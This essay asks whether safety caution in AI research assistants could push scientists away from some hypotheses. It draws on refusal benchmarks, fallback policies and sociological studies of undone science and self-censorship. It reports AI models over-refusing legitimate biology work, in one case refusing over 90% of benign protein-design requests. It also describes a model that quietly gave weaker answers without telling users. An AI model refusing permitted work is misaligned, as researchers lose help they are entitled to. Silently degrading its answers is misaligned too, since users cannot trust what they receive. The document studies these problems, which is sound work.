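# Could safety-trained AI research assistants steer science away from some hypotheses?

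## What would it mean for a research assistant to steer science?

A research assistant is an AI model, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps with software tools), that scientists use for work such as searching the literature, proposing hypotheses, designing studies or analysing data. Surveys suggest that most scientists now use AI in some form. The companies that build these models try to keep them from producing dangerous or offensive output, and this caution affects some subjects more than others. If enough researchers rely on tools that help readily with research on wheat but poorly with research on viruses, scientists might change which hypotheses they pursue for reasons unrelated to the hypotheses' merit.

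Suppose two biologists use Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the US company Anthropic. A plant biologist has two varieties of wheat, one of which flowers earlier, and asks for possible explanations and an experiment to distinguish between them. A virologist asks for the same about two strains of a virus, one of which infects cells faster. The plant biologist gets a full answer, but the virologist sees a notice that the conversation has switched to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The virologist's case follows the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Under those rules, Anthropic sends a large fraction of the biology questions it considers dual-use, including those on virology and toxicology, to the weaker model, and it does not recommend Fable for professional biology research. (Dual-use research is research whose methods or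 results could serve both beneficial and harmful ends.) The plant biologist's case is a guess, because plant science is not among the examples given there.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind under controlled conditions in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests, keeping the task the same within each set and changing only the target. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, to a protein of the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*. A molecule that binds to a toxin is a normal starting point for an antidote. The team sent the same requests to 19 models, which refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. A matched-prompt audit is a test like this one, which sends a tool requests that differ only in one sensitive feature and compares the answers.

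### Where researchers use the tools

Estimates of how many researchers use AI vary with who runs the survey. *How AI is transforming researchers’ daily work* (Evans, 2026) reports that 58% of researchers surveyed by the publisher Elsevier had used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Another publisher, Wiley, surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and put the figure at 84%, according to *AI Adoption Jumps to 84 Among Researchers*. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, found that nearly half of more than 600 scientists used some form of AI every day. A survey of about 1,200 Russian scientists by the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, with no AI company or publisher behind it, put use at 85%, according to Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026). It is far less clear how much of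 their thinking these scientists do with the tools.

The most common uses come at the start of a project. In Elsevier's survey, 61% used AI to find and summarise new studies and 51% used it for literature reviews. (Presumably these are shares of the researchers who use AI, since 61% is more than the 58% who use it at all.) Literature tools discard much of what they find before summarising the rest. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) describes how Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), rewrites the user's question as two search queries, ranks the results, and keeps the 50 most relevant passages from up to 256 snippets and 20 abstracts. This filtering has nothing to do with safety, but the reader never sees anything that scores low at this stage, whatever the reason. Newcomers to a field are the least able to notice what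 is missing, and they rely on the tools most. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), researchers who talked through their work aloud tended to turn to AI first when a subject was unfamiliar.

Researchers also use assistants to help choose what to investigate. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Scientists who were still exploring often asked the model to propose what to investigate, while those with a specific research question typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. According to the study's web page, OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Some requests are very direct, such as an Asta query in *Understanding Usage and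 Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) that asks for reviews on a topic in language teaching and then, "What is the gap?" If the answer leaves something out, the researcher has to think of it unaided.

Scientists cannot test all their ideas, so they have to rank them. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The longer the backlog gets, the less likely a low-ranked hypothesis is to be tested, so ranking it near the bottom becomes more like leaving it out.

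By the planning and analysis stages, the researcher already has a hypothesis, so an unhelpful assistant can only slow or stop the work. Elsevier found 41% using AI to draft grant proposals and 38% using it to analyse data. A complete stop is most likely when an agent runs the whole sequence. Weidener and colleagues point out that in a pipeline that chains structure prediction, sequence design and simulation, a refusal at any step ends the run.

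### Where the caution comes from

Developers can intervene earliest through data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. The model may then answer questions on the missing topic fluently but poorly, at any stage from summary to analysis, although it can still read a relevant paper that a search returns. Weidener and colleagues distinguish "cannot" refusals, which come from limited capability, from "should not" refusals, which come from policy. Data filtering carries out a policy by making the model unable to answer well, and an outsider may have no way to tell this from ordinary ignorance.

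Safety training happens later, but still before any scientist types a question. The developer trains the model to decline, soften or avoid output that the developer considers harmful. Because this training changes the model itself, it can affect everything the model writes. The model may refuse outright, summarise papers with heavier hedges than the papers themselves use, or omit a hypothesis it would otherwise have listed. The familiar side effect is over-refusal, where a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

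A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests or answers while the assistant is in use and can block or redirect them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-step system on Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) on every request, and a second model judges the input and output of any request the probe flags. On both Opus 5 and the Fable models, the checks also cover whatever the model reads, including web search results and files. A literature search can therefore trigger a classifier because of a paper it finds, even if the question was harmless.

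The developer decides separately how the system handles a flagged request. The system can refuse it or pass it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. On the Fable apps, the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one question about virulence can lower the quality of help with later questions. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the model stops after a flag unless they have set up fallback.

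Users can at least see this kind of fallback. In silent degradation, the developer deliberately gives weaker help on a topic without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a paragraph in the 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would quietly downgrade its responses to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and under Anthropic's current rules those requests fall back with a notice, as biology requests do. The episode concerned AI research, not biology, but it shows that a developer has built silent degradation.

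### A ratio for neglect

All of these are facts about tools. Steering is a claim about science: a lasting shift in which hypotheses researchers pursue, caused by the tools and not by the evidence. A simple ratio makes the claim more exact. For a hypothesis *h*,

*R*(*h*) = (share of research effort that *h* receives with the tools) ÷ (share that *h* would receive without them).

If a hypothesis would get 2% of a field's effort without AI research assistants but gets 1.5% with them, *R* is 0.75. Systematic neglect means that *R* stays below 1 for a whole class of hypotheses, for reasons other than evidence.

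The qualifications are needed because a low ratio alone means little. Shares add up to 100% both with and without the tools, so the average of *R* across all hypotheses, weighted by their shares without the tools, is exactly 1. If the tools raise the shares of some hypotheses, the shares of others must fall. A low ratio matters when it applies to a class of hypotheses with something in common, such as a resemblance to weapons work, and when it lasts beyond the first bad months after a model's launch. The comparison must also exclude shifts caused by evidence, because if assistants help researchers find out sooner that an idea is false, researchers should move on from it.

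*R* can fall even if nobody abandons a topic or works less. The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which goes back into research. If everyone in a field does 40 hours of research a week, and assistants then add seven hours for all but the tenth of researchers whose hypotheses they won't help with, that tenth's share of the total drops from 10% to 8.6%, which gives an *R* of 0.86. If a fallback model saves that tenth five hours, *R* is 0.96. The numbers are only illustrative, but on these assumptions falling back lowers *R* much less than refusing does.

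Any value of *R* is an estimate, because nobody can observe its denominator, present-day science without the tools. The estimate may also vary depending on whether effort is measured in hours, papers or money. A low value doesn't show what caused it. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, warns that using AI for new ideas may concentrate research on the same popular topics, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026). That would lower *R* for unfashionable hypotheses even without any safety measures.

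### Intended neglect and spillover

For some work, a ratio near zero is the goal. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or enhanced properties, in this case transmissibility and immune evasion. If fewer people manage to develop weapons because assistants refuse to help them, the safeguards have worked as intended. Spillover is the loss of legitimate work that shares organisms, methods or vocabulary with dangerous work.

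A lot of medical research involves pathogens or toxins. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. It sorts requests into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign but blocked as a safety margin, and clearly benign. An update in August 2026 narrowed the margin and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, but the dual-use band stayed blocked. Anthropic uses "false positives" for the remaining blocked requests in the margin, so blocking a virologist's legitimate but dual-use vaccine research may not count as an error that better tuning would fix. OpenAI has made a comparable choice, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says its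 standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

Telling harmful research from legitimate research is hard even for a company that can see the conversations. The television station KEYT reported that over 30 days Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity but could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm. The models also distinguish the two poorly. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that many of the systems they tested refused routine biology at least as often as tasks with a concealed hazard.

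Dangerous information, such as instructions for making a virus more transmissible, gives a malicious reader the means to do harm. A merely controversial hypothesis, such as one about inherited differences between human populations, does not, but people object to it because of what others might conclude from it. Scholars had terms for gaps in research before chatbots existed. "Forbidden knowledge" is knowledge considered too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. "Undone science" is research that some group outside the research establishment considers worth doing but that has been left unfunded, incomplete or ignored.

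The safeguards that developers describe in most detail concern dangerous uses. Fable's fallback rules cover biology, offensive hacking and AI development, and Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* notes that much of the safety work on scientific uses emphasises catastrophic risks. Avoidance of hypotheses that are merely controversial would more likely come from safety training, which shows users no notice. The clearest comparison across developers concerns politics rather than science. Pan and Xu, cited by Weidener and colleagues, found that models from China refuse politically sensitive Chinese-language questions substantially more often than models from elsewhere.

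### The chain behind a "yes"

Caution in research assistants would produce systematic neglect only if the tools avoided the topic, researchers followed the tools, other routes to the same hypotheses did not compensate, and nobody corrected the result.

So far, researchers have mainly measured the first link. Matched-prompt audits detect refusals and weaker answers but are poor at catching omissions. The right way to find omissions is a coverage audit, which compares the hypotheses or papers a tool offers with an independent reference list.

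It is much less certain that researchers would follow an assistant's steering. Someone who asks an assistant what to investigate may well take its suggestions, but someone who already has a hypothesis is unlikely to forget it because a model declined to help. Participants in the think-aloud study showed some resistance to using AI for ideas. The scientists Liao and colleagues studied had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they are probably keener on AI than most. Even for them, Liao told reporters, nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers.

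Researchers have many other routes, at least for now. They can ask a colleague, read the journals or try another model, and refusal rates in *RefusalBench* vary so widely that some model will usually answer. Vetted researchers can also use a model with looser safeguards through what are called trusted access programmes. Life scientists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. OpenAI's programme is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, so a virologist outside those institutions needs another route.

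The August update to Fable 5 is an example of correction. Anthropic launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked, then allowed most everyday ones about two months later. Blocked users had seen a notice each time and could complain. But a researcher who receives a list with one hypothesis missing has no reason to complain, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

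## How did scientists leave hypotheses unstudied before AI?

Long before AI, funders, regulators, colleagues and activists kept scientists away from legitimate hypotheses, often without leaving a record. Science without AI tools, the baseline for *R*, therefore never covered hypotheses evenly. Sociologists have spent decades studying why.

### Undone science

In *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, the sociologist David Hess traces the idea of undone science to an article he and three colleagues published in 2002. He uses the term for missing research that could bring significant public benefit. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), who include Hess, explain in *Undone Science* that research is expensive and that political and industrial elites set the agenda for most of the funding, so scientists tend to pursue questions that fit the assumptions and interests of people who already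 have power. They call this only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree among themselves and some projects need no grant. Even when someone does the missing research, other scientists may stigmatise the results and the people who produced them.

The clearest of their four case studies concerns air pollution. Gwen Ottinger volunteered for two environmental groups that worked with people living near refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana. Residents suspected that the emissions were making them ill. To assess overall air quality, regulators sampled for 24 hours every sixth day. Residents cared more about the worst few minutes, when a plant was flaring or had just had an accident, so they took short samples with cheap devices called buckets.

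Both sides used the same federal method to analyse their samples, which gave the residents' results some credibility. But Louisiana's legal limits for these chemicals were averages over eight hours or a year, so officials could dismiss a reading taken over minutes. In Norco, where residents had documented very high concentrations, Shell Chemical began its own extensive monitoring programme in 2002. Nobody had forbidden research into how short spikes affect people's health, but the programme followed the standard approach of measuring long-term averages, so it did not address that question.

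Jeff Howard found something similar in a dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes. US and Canadian regulators judged these substances one at a time. In the early 1990s the campaign group Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, argued that regulators should treat the whole class as suspect, because nobody could test tens of thousands of compounds individually. Howard calls such testing "undoable science" because official policy seems to imply that it will be done, but no laboratory could finish it. Industry had been developing chlorine chemistry for a century and had done far less work on alternatives. Both organisations stopped promoting the proposal in the mid-1990s.

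Sahra Gibbon interviewed more than 45 fundraisers, advocates, scientists and staff at a British breast cancer charity and found that its lay supporters had little wish to change the research agenda. They mostly raised money for genetics research, and many thought it improper for lay people to tell scientists what to study. Activism around breast cancer had grown for decades, yet the disease's possible environmental causes remained a marginal topic.

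Outside groups can see gaps that a field's own methods hide. A family living next to a refinery has a reason to ask about spikes in pollution, while an official who works with annual averages may never need to. Frickel and colleagues suggest that some undone science stays implicit until an outside group challenges the field. Their evidence is rich, but it comes from interviews and fieldwork, and three of their four cases concern health and the environment. They say they cannot settle whether the pattern holds across science, and they don't estimate how much research is missing.

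### Undone according to whom?

One objection is that what counts as "undone" depends on who is asking. Every field has endless unstudied questions, and a campaign group will pick those that suit its cause. In the breast cancer case, for example, a marginal group of advocates considered the environmental causes of the disease neglected, but most other advocates and the dominant research networks thought they were not worth pursuing.

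Frickel and colleagues describe naming a gap in research, or "undone science", as part of a struggle over research agendas, in which groups want more of some research and less of other research. What one group calls undone science can be "negative knowledge" to another group, meaning knowledge it considers dangerous or not worth having.

This reply explains the struggle well, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular gap is a mistake. The word "undone" combines the claim that nobody did the research with the claim that somebody should have. Whether anyone measured short spikes near a refinery is a matter of fact, and the answer is the same for residents and for Shell. The claim that someone should have measured them is a judgement, which needs reasons such as evidence that brief exposures could cause harm. *R* concerns only the factual claim. A low value for a class of hypotheses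 would show that researchers had moved away from it, but someone would still have to argue that they should go back.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

The fourth case study in *Undone Science* is about forbidden knowledge, which scientists themselves hold back from pursuing. In 2002 and 2003, the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 researchers at leading US universities, out of 95 approached. They included microbiologists, neuroscientists, sociologists and people who study drugs and alcohol. The first results appeared in *Science* in 2005. CBS News reported that half of the scientists felt constrained by formal limits, such as restrictions on federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research, and that even more felt affected by informal or unspoken rules. According to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*, 42% said their own work had been a target of public censure.

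Informal limits on research are much less visible than formal rules, which people can read and campaign against. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* also stressed this difference. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) returned to the same 41 interviews to study how scientists learn where the informal limits are. Quite often, scientists learned only after crossing one, when legislators, journalists, activists or an ethics board raised an objection they had not expected.

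One psychologist ran an anonymous survey that included people with HIV. An activist accused him of "murderous behavior" because the police could not use the survey to identify participants who had unsafe sex. The activist also wrote to his university and to the local police. Both supported the psychologist, but he became more inclined to ask about incidents in past years instead of recent ones, which he might have a duty to report.

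Other scientists avoided work that had gotten colleagues into trouble. An alcohol researcher told Kempner that it would be "unwise" to study controlled drinking, in which alcoholics learn to drink moderately, although scientists in other countries study it often. A colleague of his had lost state funding over such a study and left the field. A microbiologist whom animal rights activists had never attacked still avoided working with primates, explaining, "I would like to lunatic-proof my life as much as possible."

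Some avoidance rested only on intuition. One researcher thought that paying patients in vouchers when their urine tests were clean worked very well as a treatment for cocaine addiction, but his group repeatedly decided not to study it. When Kempner asked whether some incident had put them off, he called it an intuitive sense and asked her to imagine the story on the front page of the local paper. Scientists can also misjudge such limits. A microbiologist said that nobody in their right mind would apply for a grant on the genetics of race, but by the time Kempner and colleagues published their 2011 article, they could point to active research on the subject.

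Of the same 41 scientists, 37 disagreed that a journal editor should reject a paper because its results clash with social norms. Yet 39% said that they or their colleagues had chosen not to pursue or publish something because it went against the accepted dogmas of their discipline. The interviews show how avoidance works, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because Kempner's team chose the fields to capture a range of experiences. The scientists also could not report hypotheses that had never occurred to them.

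### What scientists did after an attack on their grants

Kempner later found a case that allowed her to count. In July 2003 the US congressman Patrick Toomey proposed withdrawing funding from five grants, four of them concerning sexual behaviour, at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The proposal failed by two votes. That October, after a hearing at which politicians questioned ten grants, a congressional staff member sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew no funding.

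For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers and then surveyed all 162 whose grants had come under attack. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, for example by moving from people with minority sexual preferences to married heterosexual couples. Some respondents (17%) had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four had changed careers, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

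The 17% is about 14 people. If none of the researchers who ignored the survey had dropped anything, the share among all 162 would be about 9%, which is still a lot for a controversy in which nobody lost a grant. The true share could also be higher, because three people declined to take part for fear that someone might subpoena the data. Kempner warns that the study cannot show causation, because it relied on people's memories of events from two or three years earlier and had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list. One in ten felt proud to be on the list, and some said the attack had strengthened their commitment, although they too censored themselves.

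Kempner could not use a keyword search of the NIH's public database to check whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen, because the researchers' rewording had removed the keywords.

### Censors who mean well

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argue that scientists often censor science themselves for decent reasons, whether to protect their own reputations, spare a colleague trouble or shield vulnerable groups from harm. They define censorship as obstructing an idea from reaching an audience for reasons other than low scientific quality. Hard censorship uses formal power, as when a journal retracts a sound paper. Soft censorship uses social punishment, such as ostracism, or the threat of it.

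The article, a review and research agenda, cites a national survey of US faculty in which 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. Self-reports like these don't show how much of the affected research was any good.

A study by Stephen Ceci and others, which Clark and colleagues also cite, gives firmer evidence. Ethics boards were more likely to reject a proposal to test for discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical proposal about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them consistently. Any single rejection looked reasonable, so researchers could see the double standard only by comparing decisions, as in a matched-prompt audit of an AI model.

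In *Censorship or inclusion?*, a letter to the journal, Darlow and Gray (2024) objected that the article's remedies, mainly more transparency and audits of journals, do nothing about the underlying problems that make people worry about harm. They also argued that research on a specific community should involve that community. Gray had filed an official complaint about the credibility of a New Zealand survey in the article because its response rate was so low.

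In *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) agreed that the New Zealand survey might overstate or understate self-censorship. This concession weakens one number but doesn't affect the claim about motives. They rejected the rule on participation as impractical, since outsiders have contributed insights too, and doubted that it would remove the pressure to stay silent. As an example, they cited Roland Fryer, a Black economist whose colleagues told him he would ruin his career if he published his finding of no racial differences in police shootings. But they also repeated that nobody has data on the harms and benefits of censorship, and without it neither side can show that a given act of restraint did more good than harm.

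Well-meant self-censorship is easier to study in a single discipline. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 41 scholars, mostly to collect conclusions that people in the field consider taboo. They chose ten, including the claims that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution and that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. They then invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 US universities to take a survey, and 470 answered at least part of it.

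For each of the ten statements, some of the professors were 100% certain that it was true and others were 100% certain that it was false. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average reluctance to share their own view in a professional setting ranged from 26 to 50, depending on the statement. For nine of the ten, those who believed the statement were more reluctant to share their view than those who didn't. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where those who doubted it were more reluctant. Someone listening at a conference would therefore get a skewed impression of what the profession thinks.

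Professors who probably had tenure censored themselves about as much as the rest, scoring 40.0 on an index of self-censorship against 40.6. Tenure protects against dismissal, but these professors worried more about ostracism and attacks on social media. They may have worried more than they needed to. Their fear of ostracism by peers averaged 55 out of 100, while support for ostracising a scholar who had reached one of the most taboo conclusions averaged only 15. Either professors overestimate their colleagues' hostility, or a small hostile minority is enough to make the rest afraid.

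The response rate was only about 10%, and people who keep quiet about a subject may also skip a survey about it. More importantly for the question of neglect, Clark and colleagues asked about voicing beliefs, not about dropping studies. Few of the professors wanted to discourage research on any of the ten statements. Average support for discouraging research was highest, at 23 out of 100, for the claim that genetic differences contribute to racial differences in intelligence test scores.

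### When a formal rule changed what scientists studied

None of these surveys can measure how much research disappeared. Researchers can make a better estimate for formal restrictions, because they know when a restriction began and can compare the affected field with a similar one it didn't cover.

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on newer lines. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used citation data to estimate how much American scientists would have published without the policy. Actual output was 35 to 40% below that estimate. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered, mainly through researchers at elite universities and those with partners abroad. If we use papers to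 measure research effort, *R* in the United States was roughly 0.6 to 0.65 at the low point. Worldwide, *R* was presumably closer to 1, since the policy did not apply to scientists in other countries.

Stricter laws on dangerous pathogens, by contrast, were followed by more published research on anthrax and Ebola. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened control over "select agents", pathogens and toxins officially listed as potential weapons. Kempner and colleagues mention a report that rules of this kind had discouraged some scientists. But *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) found more papers per year on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, and more authors.

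Efficiency fell, with research funding per paper rising two- to fivefold. Turnover among authors also increased, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the team used for comparison. The government was spending heavily on biodefence at the time, so some of the extra funding per paper may reflect that spending rather than the rules. Still, the case suggests that restricted research is not necessarily neglected. Rules can make research slower and more expensive and drive some people out while the field grows, provided that someone is willing to pay.

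### What carries over to AI tools

Safety training resembles the informal limits more than the formal ones. A developer may publish a usage policy, but no document lists every subject on which a trained model will hedge or leave something out. Users find these limits as the scientists in Kempner's study found theirs, by running into them or hearing that a colleague did. If a word makes an assistant refuse or hedge, a researcher might replace it, as the NIH grantees did. Often that does little harm. But one grantee said that the changes NIH staff recommended could amount to doing a different project, and a researcher who keeps softening a question to get an answer could also end up studying a different question.

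The pattern of recovery in stem-cell research may also repeat with AI. Scientists with strong institutions and foreign partners were the first to find a way around the restriction, and trusted access programmes that admit only select institutions could favour much the same people.

Gaps in past research can also weaken AI tools directly. A model learns largely from what people have written, and they have written little about the health effects of short pollution spikes or the results of American trials of controlled drinking. Even an assistant with no safety training would presumably be weak on these subjects. *R* would not reflect this weakness, because scientists were avoiding these hypotheses before the tools existed, so *R* could equal 1 while the old gaps remain.

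Scientists' motives for avoiding a hypothesis apply less directly to AI models. A model has no career to protect or colleagues to offend, so its caution depends on its developer's choices, and developers have their own reputations to consider. This difference could help a scientist with an unpopular idea. The psychology professors were reluctant to speak in front of their peers, but a conversation with an assistant is more private than a conference. If an assistant is willing to discuss a taboo hypothesis on its merits, that hypothesis might receive a larger share of research.

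The other big difference is scale. Human avoidance is uneven, because scientists differ in where they work and how they respond to pressure. American alcohol researchers stayed away from controlled drinking while scientists elsewhere studied it, and some of the researchers on the NIH list became more determined to finish their work. A safety setting reaches everyone who uses the model on the same day, whatever their temperament or country, and variety remains only because people use different models. But a developer can also reverse a setting for all users at once, as Anthropic did for most everyday biology questions in August 2026, whereas nobody could tell American alcohol researchers that controlled drinking was now safe to study.

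## How often do assistants refuse legitimate biology research?

In 2026 three teams measured how often AI models refuse legitimate biology requests. Most of the models rarely refused, but a few of the most capable ones refused a large share of requests. The three benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) gave different results for some models. Developers have also changed their safeguards since then, so a refusal rate means little without knowing when it was measured and which questions were used.

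### What the benchmarks asked

The earliest is RefusalBench (May), the set of matched protein-design requests described above. Weidener and colleagues used fixed rules to sort its targets into three tiers. The benign targets are human proteins with no biosecurity flag. The borderline ones come from World Health Organization priority pathogens or from organisms that need a BSL-3 laboratory, the second-highest of four biosafety levels. The dual-use ones are toxins, or come from BSL-4 organisms or officially listed select agents. Every model received each of the 141 requests five times, with an instruction to be a helpful computational biology research assistant. AI judges from other companies then classified the answers.

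The 18 models in the main run refused 20.0% of the benign requests, 33.6% of the borderline ones and 41.8% of the dual-use ones. The team later added a 19th model. Few models were close to the 20% average for benign requests. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, and three other Claude models refused about a third. The other 13 models refused 6% or less. GPT-5.5 refused benign requests more often than borderline ones.

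RefusalBench requires a written plan. BioSecBench-Refusal, from July, gives agents longer tasks, most with data files to analyse. Wintermute and colleagues adapted 61 "routine" tasks from published research and invented 46 "red-team" tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task, which resembles work on antivenoms, is a request for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin. One red-team task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein. The agent can discover that the protein is a toxin only by opening the attached file and examining the sequence.

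Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and files. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often. They don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every routine task, since developers may reasonably differ on how strict to be. But the methods in these tasks had already appeared in journals, so a model that refuses them applies a stricter standard than the journals did.

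The third benchmark has the most questions and the mildest results. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sorted 542 questions into three risk tiers, with a recommendation for who should get an answer:

| Tier | Questions | Examples | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Evading the screening of DNA orders | Nobody among general users |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | General virus engineering, measuring the quantity of a pathogen | Verified researchers |
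| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio put each of its questions ten times to 52 models from ten developers. Most models answered more than 98% of the related-biology questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest, at 76.3% and 78.7%, while most other Claude models answered between 86% and 89%. SecureBio concluded that over-refusal was a problem in only a minority of generally available models.

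GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 refused most of the benign requests in RefusalBench but answered about 98% or more of those in BioTIER. The type of request may explain part of the difference, because RefusalBench asks for detailed design protocols, while BioTIER's benign questions tend to be shorter and more conceptual. But this can hardly explain Kimi's results, since it refused more than 90% of requests to design something around a human protein but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk questions. The two teams may have used Kimi through services with different filters. Whatever the cause, a refusal rate measured on one set of questions can't be assumed to apply to another.

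### When a refusal counts as a success

A model that never refuses anything has no over-refusal, but it also offers no protection. Weidener and colleagues therefore also measured how well each model distinguishes between tiers, using a statistic from medical testing called Youden's *J*:

*J* = (share of dual-use requests refused) − (share of benign requests refused).

*J* is a model's refusal rate on dual-use requests minus its refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refused every dual-use request and no benign ones would score 1, and a model that refused both equally often would score 0. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 100% of dual-use requests and 76.6% of benign ones, so its *J* is 0.234. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% and 3.0%, so its *J* is 0.787, the highest in the test. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate but a *J* of only 0.038, because it refused nearly everything.

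*J* helps reveal when a model has become stricter without becoming more discerning. It fell from 0.667 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7. The newer model refused 23 requests that the older one had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and did not start answering any that the older one had refused. Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the dual-use tier, so Opus 4.7 could not improve there.

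*J* is seriously flawed for studying neglected research, though, because it counts refusals of dual-use requests as successes. In RefusalBench, these requests keep a legitimate research framing, as in the request for a molecule that binds to a *Staphylococcus* toxin. A model that helped with every request for a possible antidote and refused only explicit requests to cause harm would refuse nothing in either tier, so it would score 0, the same as a model that refused everything.

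Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that do explicitly seek harm, with no defensive or medical purpose. They use these requests to calculate *J* on their public leaderboard, and some models score far better on this second measure.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Explicitly harmful refused | *J* from dual-use | *J* from explicitly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
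| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is closest to the hypothetical model that refuses only explicit harm. The first *J* ranks it far below Grok, and the second ranks the two almost level. But the second *J* leaves out the dual-use tier, so Grok scores a near-perfect 0.970 despite refusing four-fifths of the legitimate work on toxins and dangerous pathogens. Neither version measures what researchers lose. The simplest measure of that is the dual-use refusal rate, which was 100% for all four Claude models and averaged 25.2% for models from other developers.

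BioTIER similarly scores a refusal in the dual-use tier as correct for general users. There is a good case for this, since a model cannot check who is asking. But an unverified virologist also counts as a general user, so a model's score goes up when it turns that virologist away. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, gives refusal rates of 62.9% for the catastrophe tier and 67.3% for what it describes as legitimate but exploitable research, and presents both as strengths. Beam therefore refused the legitimate research slightly more often than the questions about catastrophic harm.

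### Alarming words and useful answers

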